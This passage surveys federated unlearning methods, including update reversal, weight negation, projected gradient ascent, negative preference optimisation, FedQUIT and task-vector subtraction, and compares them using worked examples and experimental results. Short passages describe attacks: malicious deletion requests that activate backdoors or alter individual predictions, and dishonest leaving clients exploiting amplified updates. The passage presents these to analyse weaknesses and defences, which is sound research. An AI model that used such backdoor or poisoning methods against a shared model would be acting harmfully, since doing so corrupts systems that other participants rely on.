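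For the two-client tests, Mora and colleagues drew five random pairs of clients. They left out projected ascent because its reference model depends on a single client's last stored update. On the transformer, NoT recovered in about three rounds, but its forget accuracy was 15.6 points away from the retrained model's. The gap was 6.3 points for a special round and 2.3 for a regular round, but with a much longer recovery. The difference between the two rounds may come from their formulas. A special round averages the two leaving clients' updates, while a regular round in effect adds them, so at the default scales the regular round's reversal is twice as strong.

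On the prostate scans, PUF needed 42 recovery rounds and NoT needed 59. Both methods removed the leaving client's contribution about equally well. On that client's scans, PUF's score differed from the retrained model's by 3.4 points on average and NoT's by 3.9. The half-point gap between the two methods is much smaller than the variation between runs.

All these figures come from the paper that introduced PUF, in which the settings were chosen by checking which ones came closest to the retrained model. *Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026), a benchmark of twelve removal methods on medical data, provides an outside test. Before the removal, the model correctly answered 49% of the leaving client's questions about radiology images. The retrained model answered 23.5% correctly, and PUF's model answered 22.2%. On endoscopy images, PUF's accuracy on the retained data was 59.6%, compared with 59.4% for the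 retrained model. On four other image collections, the removal step ran 22 to 26 times faster than retraining.

These results confirm that PUF does little damage, but they are weaker evidence that it removes a client's contribution better than competing methods do. On the radiology questions, every method ended up between 16% and 24%. Chen and Shu conclude that methods that preserve accuracy can be ranked only on harder requests, such as removing the only client with data from a class, because the usual client removals are too easy.

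### Negating weights instead of an update

*NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025), the third method in the table, negates model weights instead of a client's updates. The server multiplies the weights of one early layer, usually the first, by −1 and leaves all other layers as they are. The remaining clients then train the damaged model in ordinary rounds. The server needs neither the leaving client's data nor any of its updates.

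Further training alone removes the leaving client's influence slowly, because once a model has finished training, the remaining clients' gradients are close to zero and more rounds hardly change the weights. Negating the first layer makes the gradients large again. The later layers were trained on that layer's original output, so when its sign changes, the loss jumps and training has to move the weights a long way. Random weights would have the same effect, but they would also destroy what the layer had learned. A negated layer still responds to the same patterns, with the opposite sign, so the rest of the network can adapt to it fairly quickly.

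Khalil and colleagues prove that negation keeps a layer useful in this sense for certain activation functions, the simple non-linear functions between layers. The proof does not cover ReLU, the most common activation function, but they offer a conjecture for it. They also tested the idea by freezing a negated first layer, randomising all the other layers and retraining the network. Its test accuracy was comparable to that of a network trained from scratch.

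Mora and colleagues object that NoT is not selective, since negation produces the same model whichever client leaves. In the worked example, if the client that favours 0 leaves instead, the retrained model is at 4. That client's update from w = 2 is −1, and a special round with scale 2 also moves the model to 4. Negating the weight gives −2 whichever client leaves. A single weight has no layers to disrupt, so the example does not capture NoT's rationale, but it does show that all of the removal has to happen in the training afterwards, which the leaving client does not join.

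With ten clients and evenly divided data, Khalil and colleagues report the following forget accuracies. Cost is the amount of communication relative to retraining.

| Data and network | Retrained | Further training only | NoT | Cost of NoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 83.1% | 85.6% | 83.9% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.0% | 88.8% | 72.0% | 83% |
| Caltech-101 (photographs of objects), vision transformer | 48.3% | 94.2% | 50.8% | 46% |

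On Caltech-101, NoT removed almost everything that further training alone left in place. Adding noise to the same layer or reinitialising it worked little better than further training alone, so the choice of negation seems to matter. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, however, NoT stayed 12 points above the retrained model. Mora and colleagues measured a similar gap of 12.5 points for the same network on evenly divided CIFAR-100, although the two groups disagree about NoT's merits.

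The two studies differ more in how much recovery training they used. Mora and colleagues stopped as soon as test accuracy had recovered, which took 6.5 rounds, while Khalil and colleagues used between about half and five sixths of the communication that retraining would have required. NoT does not always recover well in a few rounds. In Chen and Shu's benchmark, which allowed five recovery rounds for classification, its accuracy on retained blood-cell images was 21.7%, compared with 60.4% for the retrained model. NoT also had lower accuracy than its competitors in tests in *f-FUM* (2026), which presents another rival method. In one backdoor test it ended at 44.4%, while the others reached 48% to 50%.

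Negating a client's contribution is not guaranteed to be selective either. In an early experiment in *Can Federated Models be Rectified through Learning Negative Gradients?*, Tahir, Tan and Babaagba averaged five local models trained on MNIST digits and then subtracted one of them. Accuracy fell on every client's data. When they removed the second client, it fell by 1.7 points on that client's own digits and by 2.6 to 3.7 points on the others'. The clients' digits were similar, so the removed model had learned little that the others had not. Mora and colleagues' results on unevenly divided data are a better test of whether a reversal can be selective.

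### Absent and dishonest clients

PUF requires the leaving client to stay online, keep its data and train honestly one more time. Projected ascent does too, because it also starts with local work by that client. Under NoT, the client only has to send its request and can delete its data immediately.

Many clients cannot or will not compute a new update. Someone may have lost their phone, or a hospital may have deleted the records before asking to leave. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) points out that removal methods in general cannot count on clients being available after training, since participation is often intermittent or voluntary. PUF is also awkward for a person who has withdrawn consent, because it uses their data once more. The server could use each client's latest update as a substitute, but it would then have to store updates again, and the saved update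 would have been computed on an older model.

Liu and colleagues call removal without the leaving client's participation "passive", and expect it to work slightly better when the remaining clients help. One passive option is to retrain with less communication. In Nguyen and Pham's method, the server keeps a short summary of the direction in which each client has pushed the model's last layer. When a client leaves, the server retrains with only a few of the remaining clients, those whose updates usually agreed with the shared model's progress and had little in common with the leaving client's. This cut communication by about 69% compared with full retraining. *Influence-Disentangled Federated Training* describes a more ambitious approach, which separates what clients have in common from what is specific to each of them during training, so that removal takes only one subtraction and a short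 repair. An operator would have to adopt either scheme before anyone asked to leave.

A dishonest client is harder to deal with than an absent one. The server cannot see the leaving client's data, so it cannot tell whether the last update was really computed from that data. PUF also gives this update unusual weight. In an ordinary round with ten equal clients, each update has a weight of one tenth. In a special round with scale 2, the leaving client's update has a weight of 2, which is twenty times as much, and no other updates dilute it. An attacker being expelled would therefore have a large influence on the model and little reason to use it honestly.

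*BadFU* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that clients can abuse deletion requests, though not with PUF. In its experiments, a malicious client trained normally and later asked for some of its examples to be removed. The request looked legitimate, but carrying it out activated a backdoor in the shared model. Retraining does not protect against this attack, because the harmful examples remain in the training data. The attack depends on a partial deletion, since removing the client's whole dataset would also remove the harmful examples.

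*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) showed that malicious requests can also change the model's prediction for one person, for example from a high credit rating to a low one, while other predictions stay largely the same. In the paper's data, the malicious client's updates were much larger than normal ones in the first rounds, so the proposed defence is for the server to look for such updates and shrink them. With PUF, the server could apply this defence by comparing the leaving client's update with earlier ones before multiplying it by the scale. This would limit how far a dishonest client can move the model, but not in which direction.

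Checking ownership is another partial remedy. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) examines a different kind of system, in which clients send statistical summaries that the server can later delete exactly. In that system, deletion matches retraining only if the deleted data belong to the client requesting it. Ownership checks can block requests to delete data the client never contributed, but a client can still learn about others' data by submitting valid additions and watching how the model responds. Under PUF, the server can't check ownership because it keeps no record of what the client contributed.

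Clients also have reasons to distrust the server. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) warns that a provider may delay or ignore a request, and that the tests a client might use to detect this, such as membership inference attacks, can expose private information. The encryption scheme in *EFU* hides unlearning updates among ordinary ones. It works with any method in which the client computes the update, so it could stop the server from skipping a PUF request. But it would also stop the server from checking whether the update is an honest reversal.

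## Gradient ascent on the leaving client's data

With PUF, the leaving client trains as usual and the server reverses the result. In gradient ascent, the client itself runs the reversal. At every step it computes the gradient of its loss on the forget data and moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss:

new weights = current weights + step size × gradient of the forget loss at the current weights

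This is ordinary training except for the plus sign. In the worked example, the leaving client's gradient is w − 4, so each step of size 0.5 multiplies the distance between w and 4 by 1.5.

| Ascent steps | w | Leaving client's loss | Remaining client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −2.75 | 22.8 | 3.8 |
| 10 | −111.3 | 6,651 | 6,197 |

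Ascent passes w = 0, the retrained model, between the first and second steps. Smaller steps would land closer to it, but the leaving client cannot tell where to stop, because that depends on the remaining client's data, which it cannot see. Its own gradient doesn't help, since it grows from size 2 at w = 2, where the removal began, to size 4 at w = 0.

### A loss without an upper limit

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss. If the model gives the correct answer probability p, the loss on that example is −log p. This is 4.6 when p is 1% and 13.8 when p is one in a million, and it has no maximum.

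In ordinary training with cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct class's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that class, so it shrinks as the model learns the example. In gradient ascent, it grows as the model forgets. If the model has learned an example well and p is 0.99, the gradient's size starts at 0.01 and approaches its maximum of 1 as p falls towards 0. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a simple linear classifier, the weights keep moving away from where they started, by about the same amount at each step, even after the example is forgotten.

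Gradient ascent on the leaving client's data changes weights that the model also uses for the remaining clients' data. Mandal and Gottwald (2025) note in *UNO* that ascent can erase what the model learned from the retained data if the gradients on the forget and retained data overlap strongly. Such overlap is likely when clients have similar data.

### Projected gradient ascent

Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?*, kept the ascent but confined it to a region around a model that should still work for the other clients. They had in mind a small federation of organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that all take part in every round. Their procedure has five steps:

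1. The leaving client computes a reference model, (N × global model − its own last model) / (N − 1), where N is the number of clients. The global model is the average of all N clients' last models, so this leaves the average of the other clients' models.
2. Starting from the reference model, the client takes ascent steps on batches of its data.
3. After each step, it measures the distance between the current weights and the reference model. If this exceeds a radius δ, it moves the weights straight back to the edge of the permitted ball.
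4. It stops after five passes over its data, or earlier if a rule based on the distance from its own last model applies.
5. The server adopts the resulting model, and the remaining clients run recovery rounds.

Computing the reference model is equivalent to applying the reweighted subtraction described earlier to the last round only. The other clients began that round from a model the leaving client had already influenced, so the ascent and the recovery have to remove most of that influence.

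At the compromise in the worked example, the leaving client's last model is 3 and the remaining client's is 1, so the reference model is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. The first ascent step moves w to −0.5. With δ = 1, the projection then moves w to 0, the retrained model, and every later step ends there too. With δ = 0.5 the procedure would end at 0.5, and with δ = 2 at −1. The projection keeps w from diverging, but w still ends on the boundary of the ball, so the radius δ determines the result.

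Halimi and colleagues set δ to a third of the average distance between the reference model and ten random models, to keep the result closer to the reference model than to a random one. This choice does not depend on how much the client contributed. Their early-stopping rule, as printed, ends the ascent when the distance from the client's last model falls below a threshold τ, which they chose by trying values between 2 and 6. They probably meant the opposite inequality, since ascent should normally increase that distance.

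### Tests with backdoors and flipped images

Halimi and colleagues trained a small image network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters to MNIST's digits. They divided each dataset equally among five or ten clients. The leaving client had planted a 3 × 3 pixel trigger in 66% of its images when there were five clients and 80% when there were ten.

With five clients on MNIST, one recovery round after the ascent gave 95.3% accuracy on clean images and a backdoor success rate of 11.4%. Retraining took more than five rounds to match these results. The backdoor rate is similar to those Halimi and colleagues report for their own retrained models, though much higher than the 0.3% that Wu and colleagues measured for a retrained MNIST model.

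The clients had to send 167 MB of updates to reach 98.13% clean accuracy on MNIST after projected ascent, compared with 453 MB when retraining. The largest reduction on any dataset was a factor of 24.

In a second test, the leaving client mirrored most of its images and kept the labels. The savings were smaller, at most a factor of 5.8. With ten clients on MNIST, accuracy after one recovery round was 95.5% on normal digits and 55.6% on mirrored ones. Retraining needed more than ten rounds to reach the same result. Halimi and colleagues left CIFAR-10 out of this test because a model retrained without the client already recognised 71.1% of mirrored photographs, about as many as normal ones. Objects such as trucks look much the same when mirrored, so the client had made no distinct contribution to remove.

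Both tests deliberately make the leaving client's data unlike everyone else's. On the ordinary, evenly divided images used to test PUF, projected ascent fell far short of retraining.

The method also makes demands on the federation:

- The formula for the reference model is correct only if all clients took part in the last round with equal weight. If the leaving client last trained fifty rounds ago, subtracting its old model does not give the average of the others.
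- Any client might leave, so each has to keep its last model. In a federation of ten, this raises storage to about eleven copies of the model, compared with one for methods that need no history.
- Besides δ and τ, the operator has to choose a learning rate, a number of passes, a batch size and a cap on the gradients. Halimi and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images for the ascent, eight times as large as in training.

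### How badly ascent damages a model

Accuracy measured after recovery can hide the damage done by the ascent. *FedQUIT* (Mora, Valerio and colleagues, 2024) reports test accuracy immediately after the removal. Projected ascent reduced ResNet-18 to 1.0% on CIFAR-100, no better than guessing among 100 classes. The pre-trained transformer MiT-B0 fell to 10.1%, compared with 73.3% for the retrained model. A smaller radius might have done less damage, but keeping the model within the ball does not guarantee that it still works.

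The collapse did not remove the client's influence either. After about twelve recovery rounds on evenly divided data, the ResNet-18 model scored 59.1% on test images and 72.8% on the forget data. The remaining clients had none of the forget data, so the 14-point gap must come from the leaving client's earlier training. The retrained model had no such gap. A model can thus show no skill when tested and still retain enough of a client's contribution for brief training on other data to bring it back.

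Without a constraint, the damage can be worse. Mandal and Gottwald tried to make image generators forget a category, such as the digit 1. Ascent soon stopped the MNIST generator from producing ones, but it also made the other digits unrecognisable. On a collection of faces, the computation became unstable and the generator produced only white images. Alternating each ascent step with an ordinary training step on the retained data failed in both cases.

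*f-FUM* illustrates the collapse with points on a plane. Some mislabelled points near the boundary between two classes had bent the boundary the wrong way. Unconstrained forgetting pushed it away from these points and across correctly labelled ones, and recovering from this was much like retraining.

Stopping the ascent early would help if the operator knew when to stop. Zhang and colleagues tested ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model has to forget some of 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget 1% of them, it came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step and then deteriorated rapidly. The best stopping time varied between cases with no recognisable pattern.

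### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues replaced the loss with one that weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Their method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a technique that trains language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats the answers in the forget data as rejected and supplies no preferred ones. The client would minimise

NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

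where p is the probability the model now gives the original answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before the removal, and β is a positive setting. The gradient is that of plain ascent multiplied by a weight for each example:

weight = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start p equals p₀, so the weight is 1 and the first step is an ordinary ascent step. With β = 1, the weight drops to 0.18 when p falls to a tenth of p₀, and to 0.002 at a thousandth. Examples the model has already forgotten therefore hardly change it further. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO approaches ordinary ascent.

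Zhang and colleagues prove the effect for logistic regression, a simple two-class model, when the forget examples are few and have little in common. The distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO, because each drop in p makes the next update smaller.

The worked example has no probabilities, but exp(−loss) can stand in for p. With β = 1, NPO then moves w from 2 to 1, 0.77, 0.65 and 0.56. It passes 0 at the 28th step, compared with the second under plain ascent, and is at about −0.3 after 100 steps. Stopping too late therefore does much less harm than under plain ascent. But NPO still passes the retrained model, and the leaving client still cannot tell when this happens.

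On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's outputs with the retrained model's, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with training on the retained data both passed and kept most of the model's general ability. Ascent tended to produce gibberish, whereas this combined version gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors.

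The extra training also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts. In a federation, however, the retained data belong to the remaining clients. A leaving client could run only the weaker version of NPO on its own, and the others would have to do the extra training.

### Bounding the loss and alternating with the remaining clients

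*f-FUM* involves the remaining clients in the removal itself. The leaving client trains the model so that its outputs on the forget data differ from the original model's. The remaining clients then train it to match the original model's outputs and their own labels on the retained data. The two phases alternate a few times before ordinary recovery begins.

One way to measure the difference between the two models' answers is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. The forget objective therefore has an upper bound, unlike cross-entropy. At first the model and the original are identical, so both the divergence and its gradient are zero. The removal can still begin because some network components behave differently in training mode than in normal use, which makes the two models' answers differ slightly.

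A bounded loss alone does not limit how far the weights move, as *f-FUM* acknowledges. The paper's theory relies on the retained data for stability and requires that, near the original model, training on them pull the weights back more strongly than the forget objective pushes them away. The worked example shows a similar condition for plain ascent. Suppose the remaining client's small ordinary steps alternate with ascent steps by the leaving client that are ρ times as large. The model then settles near −4ρ/(1 − ρ) if ρ is below 1, and diverges otherwise. With ρ = 0.1 it settles near −0.44, and with ρ = 0.5 near −4. Alternation can therefore prevent divergence but still overshoot, so the recovery rounds must bring the model back to 0.

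*f-FUM* includes an attempt to forget 500 images of one CIFAR-10 class on a single machine, with only two alternations and one more pass over the retained data. Test error rose from 4% to 21.7% with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and to 18.6% with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit.

The comparison with projected ascent is mixed as well. When five clients trained on CIFAR-10 and one with a backdoor left, the Jensen–Shannon version reached 77.5% clean accuracy and projected ascent 66.8%. With ten clients, the two methods were almost equal. When one of ten clients with clean data left, the results were:

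| Method | Test accuracy | Accuracy of membership inference attack (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| *f-FUM*, Jensen–Shannon | 63.2% | 55.2% |
| *f-FUM*, Kullback–Leibler | 73.7% | 52.4% |
| Projected ascent | 78.9% | 64.8% |

Projected ascent preserved the most accuracy but left the client's data easiest to identify. The unbounded divergence did better than the bounded one on both measures, so bounding the loss does not determine how well removal works.

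### FedQUIT: imitating an altered teacher

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that NPO does not specify what a model should answer instead. FedQUIT specifies this by giving the leaving client a teacher to imitate, which is the current global model with modified outputs. For each forget example, the client changes only the raw score of the correct class, lowering it to the lowest score of any class. It then trains its copy of the model for one pass over the data to match the resulting probabilities.

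Suppose the model scores a picture of a truck as 5 for truck, 2 for car, 1 for ship and 0 for cat, which makes truck 93% likely. The teacher's score for truck is 0, so its probabilities are 8% for truck, 61% for car, 22% for ship and 8% for cat. The teacher no longer recognises the truck, but it still rates the picture as more like a car than a cat.

Mora, Valerio and colleagues prove that the weights can move only a limited distance per step, but plain ascent on cross-entropy has the same limit, so this cannot explain why FedQUIT is gentler. The important difference is that FedQUIT's gradient is zero once the model matches the teacher, so further steps change nothing.

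The table shows test accuracy immediately after removal and forget accuracy after recovery, both as percentages. CUB-200 is a collection of bird photographs.

| Data and network | Test accuracy, projected ascent | Test accuracy, FedQUIT | Forget accuracy, projected ascent | Forget accuracy, FedQUIT | Forget accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, even, ResNet-18 | 1.0 | 25.5 | 72.8 | 59.4 | 58.0 |
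| CIFAR-100, uneven, ResNet-18 | 1.0 | 45.2 | 37.4 | 34.6 | 33.5 |
| CUB-200, uneven, MiT-B0 | 5.4 | 47.8 | 39.8 | 38.0 | 34.4 |

On evenly divided data, FedQUIT also came closer to the retrained model than PUF, which ended at 62.8% after a special round, but FedQUIT needed ten recovery rounds and PUF about four. On unevenly divided data, FedQUIT needed only 3.7 rounds and PUF 7.3. FedQUIT also worked on text. In a federation of 80 clients predicting the next character in Shakespeare, its forget accuracy ended at 57.9%, compared with 58.6% after retraining, and it used about a twelfth as much communication as retraining.

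The scores of the wrong classes are essential. When Mora, Valerio and colleagues made all wrong classes equally likely, test accuracy on evenly divided CIFAR-100 fell to 1.6%, and forget accuracy after recovery was 67.1%. A fixed end point for training is therefore not enough on its own, since this altered teacher also provides one.

FedQUIT also trains toward a target that differs from the retrained model. Its teacher never predicts the correct class for a forget example, whereas the retrained model classifies 58% of them correctly. Forget accuracy was only 23.5% immediately after the removal, and the close match in the table emerged during recovery. Even after recovery, the confidence-based membership inference attack labelled 60.6% of the forget data as members, 5 points more than on the retrained model.

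The match in forget accuracy also depends on when recovery ends. When training continued until it had used half the communication of a full retraining, FedQUIT's forget accuracy rose to 62.6%. Most of this rise came from the model improving overall, since test accuracy also rose, to 61.7%. Projected ascent ended at 68.8% on the forget data and 61.1% on test images, so even this much further training did not remove its higher accuracy on the leaving client's data.

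## Subtracting a task vector

Instead of climbing the loss step by step, a client can train on its data in the ordinary direction and then reverse the result in one move. PUF does this with a single update. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, did it with the whole change that fine-tuning makes to a model, which they called a task vector:

task vector = weights after fine-tuning − weights before fine-tuning

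edited model = original model − scale × task vector

With a scale of 1, adding the task vector to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it moves the weights the same distance in the opposite direction. Subtraction involves no training, so it cannot diverge as gradient ascent can. The scale sets how far the weights move, though the model may no longer work after the move.

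### Task vectors and client updates

Like a task vector, a client's update is a difference in weights. A task vector usually comes from much longer training, but this may matter less than it seems. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vector's direction settled early in fine-tuning, and that vectors taken after a few hundred steps worked about as well as those taken at the end.

More importantly, a recorded update is part of the sum that produced the shared model, whereas a task vector comes from a separate training run. It measures what a model would learn from the data, which may not be anything the shared model did learn from them. Suppose the weight in the worked example is 2 because a single client's data favour 2. An outsider whose data favour 4 could fine-tune the model from 2 to 4 and subtract the difference from the original weight. The weight would move to 0, although the outsider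 had contributed nothing to the model.

In the worked example, the leaving client took part in training, which brought the model to the compromise at w = 2. Fine-tuning on the leaving client's data moves w to 4, so the task vector is +2, and subtracting it from the model gives w = 0, the retrained model. PUF's special round at scale 1 approaches the same result as local training gets longer. One step led to w = 1, three steps led to 0.25, and training to convergence leads to 0.

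The exact hit depends on two features of the example:

- *Equal weight.* If the leaving client were one of ten equal clients and the other nine favoured 0, the compromise would be at 0.4 and the task vector would be 3.6. Subtracting it would move the model to −3.2 and raise each remaining client's loss from 0.08 to 5.12.
- *Equal curvature.* If the leaving client's loss were three times as steep, the compromise would be at 3 and the task vector would be 1. The subtraction would stop at 2, halfway between the leaving client's optimum and the retrained model.

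A different scale would correct either error, but finding it requires knowing how strongly each client pulled on the model.

### The first experiments, on CLIP and GPT-2

Ilharco and colleagues wanted to make a pre-trained model, not a federated one, worse at one task without harming the rest. Their image model was CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text and can classify images from datasets it was never fine-tuned on. They fine-tuned it separately on eight datasets, including ones of car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite images, and subtracted each task vector from the original CLIP. As a control, they measured accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

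The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest and smallest of the three versions tested. The target figure is the average over the eight datasets.

| Model | Target, ViT-L/14 | ImageNet, ViT-L/14 | Target, ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.8 | 75.5 | 48.3 | 63.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 94.0 | 72.6 | 90.2 | 48.2 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 | 24.0 | 60.9 |
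| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Random vector added | 60.9 | 72.9 | 45.7 | 61.5 |

The random vectors had the same length as the task vectors in every layer. They barely changed accuracy on the target tasks, so the drop that the task vectors caused there came from their direction. On ImageNet, the random vectors did about as much damage as the task vectors, which suggests that the small loss of accuracy came from the size of the weight change. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the target tasks further but destroyed most of the model's other abilities.

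In the second experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. Among 1,000 generated texts, the toxic share fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on harmless comments instead left 1.8% of texts toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic texts but raised perplexity above ten billion, so the model could no longer produce usable language.

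### When subtraction spares other abilities

When subtracting a task vector moves the weights only a short distance, the change in another task's loss has two parts. The first depends on the subtracted vector's component along that task's gradient, and is zero if the two are orthogonal. The second grows with the curvature of the loss and the square of the distance moved, more or less regardless of direction. Subtraction is therefore safest when task vectors are short and nearly orthogonal.

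Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were usually close to orthogonal. The exceptions were vectors for related tasks. One group covered two sets of digits and a set of traffic signs, many of which show numbers, and the other covered two sets of satellite images. Adding the vector for handwritten digits sometimes improved accuracy on photographed house numbers, so subtracting it would presumably reduce that accuracy.

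Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, proved a limit on the damage. If the vector for one task is subtracted from the pre-trained model, then for any other task

increase in loss ≤ L × C × (3/2 + ε)

The bound rests on these assumptions:

- Fine-tuning on each task has converged, so the gradient of that task's loss is zero at its fine-tuned model.
- No task vector has a squared length greater than C.
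- Near the fine-tuned models the losses are smooth, with L limiting how sharply the other task's loss can curve.
- The scale lies between 0 and 1.

The remaining quantity, ε, is the largest overlap between any two task vectors, taken as the absolute value of their dot product and divided by C. (Zeng and colleagues print C² as the divisor, but the assumptions lead to this bound with C.)

The overlap of two such vectors cannot exceed C, so ε is at most 1, and the bound ranges only from 1.5 × L × C for orthogonal vectors to 2.5 × L × C for identical ones. Orthogonality alone therefore guarantees little if the vectors are long. If they are short and the loss is flat, subtraction is safe at almost any angle.

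The bound also does not depend on whether two vectors point the same way or in opposite directions. In the worked example, fine-tuning from w = 2 gives +2 for the leaving client and −2 for the remaining one, so ε is 1 and the bound on the increase in the remaining client's loss is 10. That loss instead falls by 2, because the vectors are opposed and subtracting the leaving client's vector moves the model towards the remaining client's optimum. If the vectors had pointed the same way, the subtraction would have raised the remaining client's loss.

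Clients who train one model for one task are unlikely to meet these conditions. They classify similar pictures or read similar scans, so their vectors from a common starting model should point in more similar directions than those for digits and traffic signs. They also make only a few passes over their data per round, so fine-tuning stops before convergence. If they train the model from random weights, the vectors will also be long. The conditions are easier to meet when the federation fine-tunes a pre-trained model and the clients hold very different data. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes task-vector subtraction as theoretically effective when the task to be forgotten is irrelevant to the retained tasks or contradicts them, and neither is true of two hospitals that diagnose the same disease.

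### Learning which part to subtract

If a task vector overlaps with what the model should keep, one remedy is to subtract only the part that doesn't. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, start from the total change that training made to the model and look inside it for the component due to the forget data. Their method works on one layer at a time:

1. Run the forget data and the retained data through the model and record the inputs that reach the layer.
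2. Find the few directions that account for most of the forget inputs, and do the same for the retained inputs.
3. Choose a component to subtract that uses only the forget directions. The choice minimises a sum of three penalties: one on any response to the forget directions that the subtraction would leave behind, one on the component's effect along the retained directions, and one on its size.
4. Multiply the component by a scale and subtract it from the layer's weights.

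Reaching the exact minimum requires subtracting a direction found only in the forget data at nearly full strength and a direction shared with the retained data more weakly, whereas plain subtraction uses the same strength for both.

Tang and colleagues removed groups of classes from ResNet-50 image networks and compared the results with retraining. Their summary score multiplies three factors, each of which is 1 minus the gap to the retrained model, for accuracy on the forget data, the retained data and the test images. A perfect match scores 1. These are the results for networks that started from pre-trained weights, with accuracies in per cent:

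| Removed classes | Method | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy | Test accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from CIFAR-100 (average of three groups) | Retraining | 0.0 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 1 |
| | Plain task vector | 2.3 | 95.1 | 72.8 | 0.858 |
| | *UNMERGE*, best version | 0.1 | 99.8 | 79.3 | 0.985 |
| Ten from TinyImageNet (dogs and cats) | Retraining | 0.0 | 100.0 | 74.5 | 1 |
| | Plain task vector | 0.3 | 89.7 | 62.6 | 0.789 |
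| | *UNMERGE*, best version | 0.0 | 99.9 | 73.6 | 0.990 |

Plain subtraction made the model forget the target classes almost completely, but it also damaged the other classes, which accounted for most of its shortfall against the retrained model. Test accuracy on TinyImageNet was 12 points below the retrained model's. NegMerge, which combines several task vectors before subtracting, scored only slightly better. Tang and colleagues attribute the damage to overlap between the subtracted vector and the retained directions. When they removed the penalty on that overlap, their method lost almost all of its advantage over a simple projection.

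They also ran a small test on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, with the language model Llama-3.2-3B. Comparing the result with the retrained model gave a p-value of 0.13, above the 0.05 threshold that Zhang and colleagues used for meaningful forgetting. The model scored 0.630 on general ability, compared with 0.650 for the retrained model. The best competing method they ran had a p-value of 0.09 and a general ability score of 0.633, so the advantage was modest.

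Two further tests are more relevant to client removal. In the first, the forget data were half of the images of each tree class, and the other half stayed in the retained data. *UNMERGE* lowered accuracy on both halves. In the second, the forget data were a random selection of images, and the method changed almost nothing. No other method matched the results of retraining in either test. The method removes what the forget examples have in common, and a random selection has nothing in common that the rest of the data lack. A client in an evenly divided federation holds a selection of this kind, while a client that holds all the data for several classes is closer to the requests on which the method did well.

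*UNMERGE* also needs layer inputs from both the forget data and the retained data. In a federation no single party has both, so the clients would have to send summaries of their layer inputs to the server, and those summaries could reveal private information.

### Task vectors in a federation

In *Towards Robust Knowledge Removal in Federated Learning with High Data Heterogeneity* (Santi, Salami and Calderara, 2025), every client starts from the same pre-trained model and trains two task vectors on its data. One is used in federated training. The other, the standalone vector, stays with the client and is never combined with what other clients have learned. When a client leaves, it sends its standalone vector to the server, which subtracts a multiple of it from the shared model. Removal takes one round of communication, but every client has to train and store a second vector in case it later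 leaves.

To make subtraction more accurate, they replaced the network with a linear approximation around its pre-trained weights. In a linear model, the effects of task vectors on the output add up, so subtracting a vector exactly cancels the effect of adding it. But the standalone vector is not the one that went into the shared model. Suppose that training starts at w = 0, the remaining client's data favour 3 and the leaving client's favour 4. The shared model ends at 3.5 and the retrained model at 3. The standalone vector is 4, and subtracting half of it, the leaving client's share, gives 1.5. This removes much of what the model would have learned from the remaining client alone. A task vector computed from the trained shared model would be 0.5, and subtracting it would give 3.

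Santi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 196 types of car and 45 types of satellite image. They divided the images with three degrees of unevenness, set by a number β (smaller is more uneven). The table shows accuracies in per cent.

| Images, β | Overall, before removal | Overall, right after | Overall, after recovery | Leaving client, right after | Leaving client, after recovery | Leaving client, retrained |
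|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, 0.05 | 84.4 | 73.7 | 90.2 | 10.0 | 53.7 | 65.5 |
| Satellite, 0.1 | 88.4 | 76.9 | 91.9 | 31.7 | 81.4 | 92.7 |
| Satellite, 0.5 | 93.5 | 53.1 | 95.0 | 14.3 | 90.5 | 94.7 |
| Cars, 0.05 | 81.8 | 20.0 | 85.9 | 1.5 | 49.2 | 47.5 |
| Cars, 0.1 | 83.3 | 44.5 | 87.0 | 6.4 | 57.6 | 54.8 |
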